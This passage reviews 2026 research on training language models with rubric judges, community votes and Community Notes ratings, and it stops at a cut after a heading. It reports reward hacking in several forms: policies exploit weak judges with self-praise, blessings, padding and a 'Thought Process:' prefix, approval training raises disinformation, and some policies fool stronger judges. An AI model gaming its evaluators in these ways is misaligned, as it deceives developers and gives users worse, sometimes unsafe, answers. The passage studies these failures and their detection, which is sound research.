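Language models may also be poor substitutes for researchers at the proposal stage. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers and three language models each rate the same 2,000 ideas, then trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores. The reward model trained on Gemini 3.7 Flash's ratings agreed with Claude Haiku 4.5 on which of two ideas to rate higher 91% of the time, but with the two researchers only 60% and 53% of the time. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the reward models trained on language models'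 ratings were also given a literature review, and those trained on human ratings were not. Still, the result suggests that three language models voting together are less independent than three researchers would be, and may share preferences that researchers don't.

Gu and colleagues also tested training a policy on such a reward alone. Their full method deducts points when a second model judges an idea unfaithful to earlier work, unoriginal, infeasible, insignificant or incoherent. They removed these deductions for a policy whose reward model had learned from the ratings of one of the language models, GPT-5.6 Terra, and then had Terra compare its ideas with the full method's. Terra preferred the full method's idea in 69 of 76 cases. Without the deductions, the policy had probably learned to produce ideas that scored well with the reward model but not with Terra. Alternatively, the deductions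 may have added information about Terra's preferences, since Terra's ratings also covered novelty, significance and feasibility.

Neutral rewriting had a smaller effect. In the full method, a model rewrites every idea in neutral language before the reward model scores it, so that promotional phrasing can't raise the score. Terra preferred the full method to a version without this step in 45 of 76 cases, which suggests that the step helps, but the difference could be due to chance.

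### Learning from what a community accepts

Many communities have no citations and no usable record of which answer people preferred. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) propose learning from the posts a community keeps and responds to. The method relies on an encoder, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers. These numbers act as coordinates in space, and texts with similar meanings get nearby positions. If a community repeatedly accepts similar replies in similar situations, those replies form a cluster, and a new reply near the middle of the cluster probably fits the community's norms.

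Training has four steps.

1. Find the 150 earlier conversations most similar to the current one.
2. Look up the positions of the replies that the community accepted in them.
3. Score each candidate reply by how densely those accepted replies surround it.
4. Treat the candidate with the higher density as chosen and the other as rejected, and train the policy with DPO.

The density is an average of e^(−d²/2σ²) over the accepted replies, where d is the distance from the candidate to an accepted reply and σ sets how quickly influence fades with distance. Suppose there are three accepted replies and σ is 1. A candidate at distance 1 from all three has a density of 0.61. A candidate that almost copies one of them (distance 0.2) but is at distance 3 from the other two has a density of 0.33. The method therefore scores a reply that resembles many accepted replies higher than a near-copy of an unusual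 one.

Gerard and Volkova first checked whether density agrees with votes, using seven communities from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They estimated density from all the comments, without looking at the votes. Then they tested how often voters preferred the comment with the higher density, and compared the result with that of SteamSHP-XL, the reward model trained on Reddit votes.

| Community | Density, without votes | Reward model trained on votes |
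| --- | --- | --- |
| r/askhistorians | 72% | 74% |
| r/askhr | 71% | 75% |
| r/asksciencefiction | 65% | 72% |
| r/asksocialscience | 64% | 80% |
| r/changemyview | 61% | 68% |
| r/askbaking | 60% | 65% |
| r/askculinary | 57% | 72% |

Much of what voters prefer is therefore what is typical for the situation, though the share varies greatly. The near-tie in r/askhistorians rests on only 164 test pairs. Comparing replies with the whole community instead of with similar conversations lowered accuracy everywhere, to between 49% and 68%, because a suitable reply to one question may be wrong for another. Density also matched the votes more often when voters favoured one comment by a wide margin.

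The researchers then applied the method to communities for which no preference pairs exist. They chose eating disorder support communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums, and Russian-language groups on the social network VK that document and discuss an armed conflict. Replies, upvotes, likes and reposts indicated which posts the community had accepted. Asking members of a support community to label pairs of replies could have exposed them to distressing material again.

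Three small language models judged the outputs. The density-trained model won 72% to 81% of comparisons against an ordinary assistant, depending on the community, and 60% to 66% against the same assistant with examples of community posts in its prompt. It won only 54% to 58% against a model trained just to imitate the community's posts. (For the Reddit community, the paper's table gives 53.8% and its text 58.8%.) Most of the improvement over an ordinary assistant therefore seems to come from imitation, with the preference signal adding a modest amount.

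The judges assessed relevance (whether a reply fits the conversation) and authenticity (whether it sounds as if a member had written it). On 200 examples, they agreed with the majority of three human experts 78% of the time, although the experts agreed only moderately with one another. These results are good evidence that acceptance reflects tone, framing and local habits, which are largely matters of style. Nobody measured whether the replies were medically sound or would help a person with an eating disorder.

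That omission matters because a community may accept harmful advice. Gerard and Volkova warn that the method reproduces whatever norms a community has, including misinformation, and that acceptance isn't the same as endorsement. Acceptance reflects the active members, the moderators and the platform's ranking, while people who only read or who left in frustration have no influence. A coordinated group could also change the signal by flooding a forum with posts and likes. Gerard and Volkova consider the method unsuitable for whole platforms, and without consent and oversight they would use it only as "an analytical instrument".

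They also describe a simpler failure, in which the method ranks two replies that are both far from any the community has accepted. In a discussion about buying the weight-loss drug semaglutide from pharmacies that mix their own version, a real reply, apparently from a doctor, warned that nobody could guarantee the drug's safety. The two replies that the method compared were generated. One, written as if by a pharmacist, asked about a shortage, and the other explained the keto diet. Their densities meant very little, but the method still ranked the keto reply higher. DPO would treat this ranking like any other, so the policy can learn from noise wherever the community has accepted few similar replies. A developer could presumably reduce the problem by dropping pairs in which both densities are low.

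### What a pooled signal averages away

Citations pool the judgements of thousands of scientists who want different things from research. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate what researchers can largely agree on from what they can't. They score each proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria (generality, novelty, importance, simplicity, depth and algorithmic complexity), then learn how much weight each researcher gives to each criterion.

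Suppose that proposal A scores 3 for novelty and 1 for generality, and proposal B the reverse. A researcher who gives novelty twice the weight of generality values A at 7 and B at 5. A colleague with the opposite weights values A at 5 and B at 7. A model that averages their weights values both proposals at 6, even though each researcher has a clear preference. Averaging loses nothing when one proposal is better on every criterion, because everyone prefers it.

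To measure how much accuracy is lost by pooling real people's preferences, Fan and colleagues asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to choose between proposals. Each made 15 choices for training and 10 for testing. Models were scored on the share of choices they predicted correctly, with more weight on those the researcher was confident about. The pooled model scored 0.680, and a version adapted to each person scored 0.693. With 70 test choices, this difference is less than one choice, so pooling lowered the score by almost nothing on average. Two of the seven made opposite choices on the same pairs, and in these cases the adapted model predicted more of their choices than one that could only change the weights.

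The two PhD researchers in Gu and colleagues' study also had fairly similar tastes. A reward model trained on the second researcher's ratings ordered 74.7% of the first researcher's pairs correctly, compared with 76.6% for a model trained on the first researcher's own ratings. For the second researcher's pairs, the figures were 74.6% with the first researcher's ratings and 80.0% with their own. In this small sample, a model could learn most of one person's preferences from the other's ratings.

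It is less clear whether personal training gives better ideas. The two PhD researchers each compared ideas from a policy trained on their own taste with ideas from GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. One preferred their own policy's ideas in 19 of 30 cases and the other in 17, but choosing at random would give 19 or more about 10% of the time. Neither researcher compared their own policy with one trained on the other's ratings, which would have tested the value of personal taste more directly. The language model raters did make that comparison, and each preferred the policy trained on its own ratings.

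A citation-trained judge can also serve as a starting point for learning one person's taste. When Fan and colleagues replaced their pooled model with the judge from Tong and colleagues and adapted it in the same way, it scored 0.644. A general-purpose judge scored 0.583, and a judge that applies a checklist to research proposals scored 0.667. The sample is too small to rank the three judges reliably, and the citation judge had no clear advantage over the checklist judge.

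Pooling may do more harm when a model generates ideas than when it predicts choices. A prediction that suits most researchers is still useful to the rest as a first guess. But a policy trained on a pooled reward learns to write the kind of idea that wins most often, so every researcher who uses it gets that kind of idea. Researchers with unusual priorities, who might have pursued directions that others overlooked, would benefit least. Tong and colleagues list recognizing distinctive and diverse ideas as future work. A loss of variety would not show up in their win rates, which compare only two ideas at a time.

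## Experiments that check the reward against an independent measure

Language models preferred the ideas of the citation-trained policy, but their judgements measured the same thing as the reward. To find out whether a higher score means better answers, researchers need a second measure that is not used in training. Experiments with such a measure point to three separate causes of reward hacking. The judge may misapply the checklist, the checklist may omit something important, or the audience may approve of false claims. The remedy depends on the cause, because a better judge can't make up for a missing item, and a complete checklist doesn't help if nobody can tell which claims are true.

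### The judge misapplies the list

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the judge's mistakes from faults in the checklist. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, each with its own checklist. One language model judged the answers during training. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the trained model's answers to 300 test questions. The panel's grades had no effect on training. Both scores used the same answers, checklist items and weights, so any difference comes from how the judges applied the checklist.

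In each field, the researchers ran the training once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched the panel's majority verdict on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, matched it on 92% in both fields but costs much more to run.

They then looked at what the policy had just learned, using newly credited items, which the training judge passes at one check after failing them at the previous one. The table gives the share of these items, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

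| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

A high share at the start can come from the judge's ordinary errors, even if the policy isn't exploiting them. Suppose an answer meets 30 of 100 items, and the judge misses 7 of those and wrongly passes 10 others, which is roughly the weak judge's error rate in medicine. The judge then passes 33 items, and 30% of the passes are wrong. The rise in the share is better evidence of exploitation. Some of that rise is expected once real improvement slows, because false passes then make up more of the new passes. But the weak judge's score kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off, so the number of false passes was also growing. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to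 0.38 by step 250 and had fallen to 0.36 by step 450. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern with the weak judge.

HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria, provided a further check on the medical runs. The policy's initial score was 0.214. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, a pattern much like the over-optimisation curve. The paper reports this drop as a loss of 25% of the gain, although its table gives about 19%. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

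The panel consists of language models, so its verdicts can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel members and both training judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 pass/fail labels per field, using an agreement score from 0 to 100 that weights passes and fails equally. The strong judge agreed with experts about as well as the panel members did, scoring 80 in both fields against their 79 to 81. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. In the strong judge's runs, the panel rejected 15% to 28% of new credits, and some of those rejections may be mistakes. Panel mistakes are a less likely explanation for the rejections in the weak judge's runs, because that judge agreed less with experts and the share of rejected credits grew.

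### Which mistakes a policy finds

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false passes and had a language model describe what had gone wrong in each. In about a third of them, the item required two things and the answer supplied only one. In others, the judge inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted text that was on topic but lacked the specific statement the item required. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly identical. Limiting each item to one requirement should therefore help with any judge, though the researchers did not test this.

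Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a policy discovers a judge's weakness by planting the weakness themselves. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward of

clean score + 0.5 × bonus

where the clean score comes from an ordinary checklist judge, and the bonus is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise of the answer within the answer, and a fixed layout. None of them makes an answer better. The researchers recorded the two parts separately, so they could see when the policy began to chase the bonus.

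Each feature was tested on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, and on HealthBench. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

| Planted feature | Dataset | Exploitation begins at step | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blessing | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Fixed layout | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
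| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in poor answers. Self-praise mostly came with poor answers, so training on the clean score discouraged it at first, and the policy took much longer to learn to exploit it. There were only six runs and the order isn't perfect, but the result suggests that a policy will first exploit features that already accompany good answers. For a community that votes on answers, those might be links, a confident explanation or a tidy layout.

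The exploitation also damaged the policy's real ability. On IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints, training without a planted bonus raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 23.7. On HealthBench, the score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus and fell to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus. The bonus for blessings did less harm, leaving the HealthBench score at 43.2. However, on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole answers, the self-praising policy from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also favours self-praise, in which case a developer who relied on that benchmark would have picked the worse model.

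A bonus of 0.5 for one feature is probably a cruder flaw than most real judges have, but the pattern doesn't seem to depend on the size of the bonus. With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, features with lower odds ratios still took longer to discover.

### Stronger judges, early stopping and monitoring

There is good evidence for replacing a weak judge with a stronger one. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the stronger judge stopped the growth in false credits and prevented most of the later decline on HealthBench. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which judges that were right at most 81% of the time left the policy worse than it started, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. The thresholds must vary with the task, since the weak judge in the medical runs produced some real improvement.

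But the survey's main finding is that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow training, whereas a policy can learn to trigger systematic ones. In one study, a judge tended to accept answers that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs eventually consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Another team retrained a judge on the tricks that had fooled it. This cut false acceptances during training from 655 to 42 on average over ten runs, but a new search still found tricks that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

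Early stopping needs a signal that tells the developer when to stop. The training judge's score is no use for this, because in every run by Mahmoud and colleagues it peaked at or near the end. They propose a signal that needs no judge. The policy writes answers to the test questions with the checklist in its prompt, and the developer calculates how probable it would find the same answers without the list:

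gap = average per token of ln P(answer | question) − ln P(answer | question and list)

If each token (a word or part of a word) is on average 20% less probable without the list, the gap is ln 0.8, or −0.22. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to follow the list without being shown it. In all four main runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score did. Stopping at the gap's peak had only a small benefit. With the weak medical judge, it lost at most 0.13% in panel score across three model sizes, while stopping at the training judge's peak lost 0.45% to 1.81%.

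The same measurements showed a much larger effect from putting the list in the prompt. With the list there, the untrained model had a panel score of 0.75 in medicine, while training without the list in the prompt never raised the score above 0.38. Developers can't do this when each question needs its own list and nobody has written one for the question a user has just asked. But a community whose rules are the same for every answer could put them in the prompt, and might gain more from that than from training.

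Wang and colleagues built an automatic monitor that searches the training log for habits that become more common as scores rise. It has access to the prompts, answers, checklists and total scores but not the clean score. It flagged all six exploited runs, five of them within 16 steps of the reference point, while two simpler monitors that read each step in isolation missed three. Because all six runs were exploited, the test doesn't measure how often the monitor would raise a false alarm. The result is consistent with the proof by Moya and colleagues that a training record alone can't reveal accepted errors, because the monitor is a language model that also uses what it learned before reading the log. It relies on that knowledge of what makes a good answer to recognise self-praise as a trick. It would have more trouble with a false medical claim that it also judged to be true.

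### The list leaves something out

In the second part of their study, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers to 500 questions from the untrained model and from the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the questions when it used the checklist, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it didn't. The same three models graded the answers both times, so the reversal must come from the checklist's criteria.

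The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities, again without the list.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

All three graders agreed on the direction of these changes, except for safety, which barely changed. The overall decline was about twice as large with the weak judge as with the strong one. In science, the strong judge's policy came closer to its starting point, but graders without the list still preferred it in only 37.6% of comparisons.

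The contents of the lists probably explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 items and found that 90.2% of the weight went to items that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format. Only 8.6% went to items about avoiding something, such as false statements or invented details. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the first type by weight, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second, down from 51.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to almost any answer. The answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

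This evidence is correlational. The list scores, length and number of false claims rose together, but the researchers did not retrain the policy on lists with more penalties to see whether the harm went away. They also trained only one policy per setting.

The drop in factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00 doesn't necessarily mean that the policy became less reliable claim by claim. The longer answers contained more false claims, but higher scores on items that reward inclusion were associated with almost no change in the share of claims that were false. Under the grading instructions, an answer gets a 5 for one or two false claims and a 3 for three or four, so an answer three times as long with the same error rate will get a lower mark. This is reasonable for medical advice, where a reader may act on any one of the claims.

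The harm was milder on HealthBench questions. The overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41, and graders without the list preferred the untrained model on 407 questions and the trained one on 311. A likely reason is that the trained model's answers to these questions grew by a factor of only 1.7, rather than 2.8. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder result to HealthBench's lists, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoidance, but this can't explain the ratings because the model had trained on the other lists and the graders saw no list.

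The check against human experts covered single items, not these overall preferences, so nobody knows how often doctors would agree with the graders. Agreement among three models is also weaker evidence than it seems. According to a study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, judges' errors overlap so much that nine leading models are worth about two independent votes.

### A controlled test of padding

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids uncertain graders by using a task that a program can score exactly. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, has to name the features of a request (such as the tool or the user's role) that explain why an access rule allowed or blocked it. A request has ten features with 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can check them all and find every smallest set of features that is enough to settle the decision.

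An explanation's true score combines recall, the share of such a set that it names, with precision, the share of its named features that matter:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The program also deducts points for excessive length or a wrong decision. Suppose three features matter, and the explanation names those three and five others. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 3/8, so its true score is 0.55, but a checker that ignores precision would give it full marks.

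The researchers trained the policy for 150 steps with either the exact reward or one of several flawed versions, and calculated the true score throughout. This score started at 0.731. The table gives averages where there were two runs.

| Reward used in training | True score at the end |
| --- | --- |
| Exact | 0.871 |
| Exact formula, but a language model reads which features the explanation names | 0.865 |
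| Exact formula, with 5% random misreadings of each feature | 0.821 |
| Correct decision only | 0.714 |
| Recall only | 0.692 |
| Exact formula, with 15% random misreadings of each feature | 0.663 |
| Whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.653 |

Two of these checkers, the recall-only one and the one that tests whether the named features are enough, never penalise irrelevant features. With both, the policy learned to pad its explanations. In the recall-only run, the number of named features rose from about 6 to more than 7, while the policies trained on the exact reward ended at about 4. On unseen rules, the recall-only checker gave a score of 0.974 when the true score was 0.692. Random misreadings at 15% did as much damage, but the flawed checker's score was then lower than the true one, so a developer would have seen that something was wrong.

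This supplies some of the causal evidence that the medical study lacks. The recall-only reward resembles a checklist on which every item rewards inclusion. The policy pads its output under that reward and becomes more selective once precision is added. However, the task is very different from medical advice, and the amount of damage varied. In ten further runs with other software, settings and models, the checker that tests whether the named features are enough always produced a worse policy than the exact reward did, but the gap was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally.

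The language model judge only had to read which features an explanation named, and it usually ranked explanations correctly. In the single run with this judge, training went about as well as with the exact reward. This suggests that a judge can be good enough when it has a precise question to answer and a complete formula for combining the answers.

Arunkumar and colleagues also showed how to find such flaws before training. They wrote explanations of known quality, some padded, and measured how often each checker scored the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. The error rate was 50% for the decision-only checker and 21% for the checker that tests whether the named features are enough. A group could test its own checklist the same way by adding irrelevant advice or a false claim to good answers and seeing whether the score falls.

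### Repairing an incomplete list

Adding penalties is the most direct remedy, and the comparison between recall alone and the exact reward supports it. Penalties are harder to add in open-ended writing. As Mahmoud and colleagues point out, a list can include the facts an answer should contain, but an answer can mislead in too many ways to list. A general item such as "contains no incorrect statements" depends on the judge noticing the errors. Such items made up 3.6% of the weight in the medical lists, and the trained policy passed them slightly more often than the untrained one (39.1% against 36.2%), even though graders without the list rated its answers as less correct.

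Another approach keeps the items but changes how they are combined. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a plain sum lets a policy make up for a missing critical decision with advice nobody asked for, much as the answer with the dangerous dose of sodium bicarbonate still earned half the reward. In one medical answer from a policy trained on such sums, the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. The trained policy covered more of its list than the untrained model, but scored lower for appropriateness on physicians' criteria it had not trained on. When the researchers grouped the same items so that those in a group had to be met together, the policy recovered a third of the loss. Shortening the answers recovered almost none of it, so length alone did not explain the problem in these consultations.

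*Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the list unchanged but scores only a random subset of its items at each step, which should make it harder for the policy to earn a high reward from a few easy items. Neither this method nor early stopping can add an item that nobody wrote. The early-stopping signal that Mahmoud and colleagues propose compares the policy's output with what the policy would write if it could see the list, so the signal also misses anything the list omits. With the strong judge, this signal kept improving to the end of training, even though graders without the list preferred the untrained model.

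Researchers can fix the list itself before or during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the lists beforehand, and presents this as an addition to methods like random dropout. If the lists are updated during training, their writers can see what the policy has started to do, such as adding a disclaimer to every answer. Mahmoud and colleagues recommend this but did not try it. There is little evidence for most of these remedies. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models.

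### The audience approves of what is false

Votes and reactions need no list, so there is nothing to misapply or leave out, but the audience may not be able to tell whether a claim is true. In 2024, Wen and colleagues reported that ordinary RLHF could make a model better at persuading people that its answers were right without making it right more often.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for customers, campaign messages for voters and social media posts for readers. El and Zou measured how much more approval the models won after training and, separately, how much more often the models' text was misleading.

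| Audience | Gain in approval | Change in false or misleading content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Voters | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Readers | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

The campaign messages also contained 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and the posts encouraged harmful behaviour 16.3% more often. In each setting, false content grew by a larger percentage than approval did. These are relative changes, though, so the near-tripling of disinformation in posts could have started from a low level. The increases appeared even when the models were instructed to stay truthful, so an instruction in the prompt is a weak defence if breaking it increases the reward.

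The experiment is the closest of these to community feedback training, because the reward is approval by a crowd. But a simulated reader has only the text to judge by, whereas a real customer finds out whether the product works, and a member of an expert forum may know that a claim is wrong. The results therefore apply best to audiences who judge quickly, know little about the subject and don't revise their verdict later. Real audiences of that kind might be harder or easier to mislead than the simulated ones.

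A stronger judge isn't a reliable substitute for an audience that can check the answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained on the verdicts of reasoning models learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge meant to provide the true score. One of these policies won 89.6% of its comparisons on a public test of creative writing. Any judge that relies only on the text can be fooled in the same way.

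Moya and colleagues proposed independently auditing accepted answers, the remedy with the best support in theory. They tested it on a small task in which a model with half a billion parameters rewrites a string of digits by given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a hint that was correct only in those two. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then audited accepted answers and added a correction that makes the known errors less likely without slowing the rise in acceptance. The policy's answers were correct 97.2% of the time when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% of the time when they audited a quarter of them.

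So few audits worked so well partly because all the errors were alike. Once the policy stops copying the hint in the audited cases, it tends to stop in the others too. False claims on a forum are more varied, so learning that one is false may reveal little about the next. Gupta and Joshi also report an experiment in which a trusted checker replaced the flawed one at regular intervals. Every ten steps was enough when the flaw had only limited the policy's improvement, but when the flaw had caused a collapse, the trusted checker was needed every second step. At that rate, a community would need people to verify about half of what the policy trains on, which for most groups would take far more work than voting.

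## Field evidence from Community Notes on X

X publishes the notes, ratings and scoring program for Community Notes, so researchers can study how a community judges model-written text outside the laboratory. By June 2026, X's staff were also running a model trained on those judgements, and its notes competed with notes from other contributors.

All Community Notes volunteers start as raters. They may write notes only after their ratings have helped five notes reach a verdict, according to *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025). If a note's bridging score passes a threshold of about 0.4, it gets "helpful" status and appears under the post for every reader. A note with a poor enough score gets "not helpful" status, and all other notes stay in a queue marked "needs more ratings". Most of these never leave the queue, partly because a note effectively needs ten ratings to become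 helpful.

### The proposal and its risks

Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, proposed using a predicted bridging score as a training reward. They wanted models and people to write notes, but only people to rate the notes.

Besides helpfulness hacking (persuasive but false notes) and blandness, the proposal lists two risks that concern the volunteers. Human writers might lose interest once machines produce most of the notes, and raters might face more notes than they can read. To help raters, Li and colleagues suggest having one model attack a note and another defend it, so that raters judge an argument instead of assessing the note from scratch. They also suggest reusing notes that raters have already approved when the same claim appears in a new post.

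### Choosing drafts with a simulated jury

An earlier project, *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024), had already built most of the reward. It aimed to get more useful notes shown, because for 91% of posts with a proposed note, no note won enough support to appear. For each post, GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 drafts that combined the notes volunteers had proposed. A simulated jury scored the drafts and the program kept the best one, but the project did not use the scores to train GPT-4o-mini.

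The jury predicts individual ratings. A neural network, developed on 2.1 million real ratings, uses the text of the post and the note, plus the rater's generosity and position in the bridging formula, to estimate the probability of each of the three possible ratings. The program samples a rating for each juror from these probabilities and computes the bridging score from the results. Always using the most likely rating instead would bias the score. For example, a juror with a 50% chance of answering "helpful", 30% "somewhat helpful" and 20% "not helpful" has an expected rating of 0.65, but would always be counted as 1. For 70% of the posts it had not seen, the jury picked the note that real raters had scored highest, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

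De and colleagues then paid 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, to compare the winning drafts with the best existing notes on 100 posts. The participants preferred the winning draft 75.2% of the time. In a follow-up with 20 people and 40 posts, participants preferred the winning draft to a randomly chosen draft by the same model 61.5% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds across the two experiments, a random draft would beat the best existing note about 65% of the time. Choosing the draft by jury would then account for somewhat less than half of the improvement, and having a model merge the notes would account for the rest.

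The test favoured the method, because the researchers used only posts for which the jury had scored the draft above both the best existing note and the 0.4 threshold. When they computed bridging scores from the participants' own ratings, the drafts averaged 0.32. This doesn't prove that the jury's scores were too high, because each draft had only about five ratings and the scoring program pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. But the jury probably did overrate the drafts somewhat, since choosing the best of 100 drafts by an imperfect score favours those whose scores are too high by chance.

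The program rejected drafts that contained opinions, biased language or links that no volunteer had supplied. It did not check whether the links supported the claims. De and colleagues leave that check to future work.

### A prompted writer on the live platform

Paid participants may be more patient than volunteers scrolling through X. Li and Bakker therefore ran their own AI note writer, which they had not trained on ratings, on the platform from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X for evidence. GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one, following instructions that the researchers had refined by hand. The system wrote no note for 36% of the posts it retrieved, mostly because they didn't seem misleading.

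It published 1,614 notes, and volunteers wrote 1,332 on the same posts. Together these notes collected 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters, who could see which notes came from an AI writer. Li and Bakker estimated how much higher a rater would score the model's notes, on the scale from 0 to 1, given the rater's position f on the political line:

advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

Negative positions are left-leaning and positive ones right-leaning.

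| Rater's position | Estimated advantage of the model's notes |
| --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.00 |
| −0.5 | +0.10 |
| 0 | +0.10 |
| +0.5 | +0.01 |
| +1 | −0.17 |

Centrist raters scored the model's notes about 10 points higher out of 100. The advantage disappears at around −1.0 on the left and closer to the centre, at +0.55, on the right. When Li and Bakker sorted raters into three groups instead, the advantage was about 10 points among neutral and left-leaning raters and 1 point among right-leaning ones. The group averages support their summary that the model's notes did better across the political spectrum, but the advantage on the right was very small.

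The reasons raters ticked help explain the preference. Raters who found a note at least somewhat helpful credited the model's notes with good sources more often (58.2% against 51.2%) and with unbiased language slightly more often (48.3% against 45.5%). In less favourable ratings, raters complained less often that the model's wording was argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%). The model's notes were also longer, at 36 words against 27, and needed about two and a half more years of schooling to read. Raters called them clear just as often, so the preference for easy reading seen on Reddit doesn't seem to carry over to fact-checking.

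The model's main weakness was writing unnecessary notes. Raters said the note wasn't needed in 36.6% of the less favourable ratings of its notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. Often the model had corrected a joke, satire or an opinion as if it were a factual claim.

### Why the rate of helpful status disagrees

Only 13.07% of the model's notes reached helpful status, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. By that measure alone, people would appear to write better notes.

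Timing accounts for at least part of the difference. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, while volunteers could write at once. On posts where both had written, 66% of the human notes came before the model's, and early notes are visible for longer. The median human note collected 51 ratings and the median model note 22. Under the simplified penalty, with the illustrative strength of 5, a note that deserves 0.45 would score 0.41 with 51 ratings and appear under the post, but with 22 ratings it would score 0.37 and stay in the queue.

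Li and Bakker dealt with this by keeping only raters who had rated every note on a post and recomputing the scores from their ratings, so that all notes on a post had the same raters. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. The model's notes scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18. The model's notes also reached helpful status slightly more often (2.40% against 1.89%), but that difference could be due to chance. Both rates are low because each note had only about eight ratings left.

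Comparing each rater's own ratings makes the model's advantage look smaller. When the same person rated both a model note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71.0% of the time. The person rated the model's note higher in 15.8% of comparisons and the human note higher in 13.2%. Reading order may have affected these results, because a rater who has already learned the facts from one note may find the next less useful. Overall, the evidence suggests that a prompted model wrote notes at least as acceptable as the volunteers' and probably slightly more so.

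Across the whole platform, however, AI notes reached helpful status more often than human notes. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street Institute, covered every AI writer from September 2025 to March 2026 and found rates of 18.0% for AI notes and 8.9% for human notes. The choice of posts probably explains much of this gap, because AI writers work from posts that users have flagged, while people can write on any post. In Li and Bakker's data, volunteers writing on the same posts as the model reached 18.02%, about twice the human average for the platform.

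The R Street Institute prefers to count only notes that received a verdict. By that measure, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were rated helpful, a gap of 20 points. Li and Bakker's figures compare AI and human notes on the same posts, and the same calculation gives about 92% and 81%, a gap roughly half as large.

### A writer trained on community data

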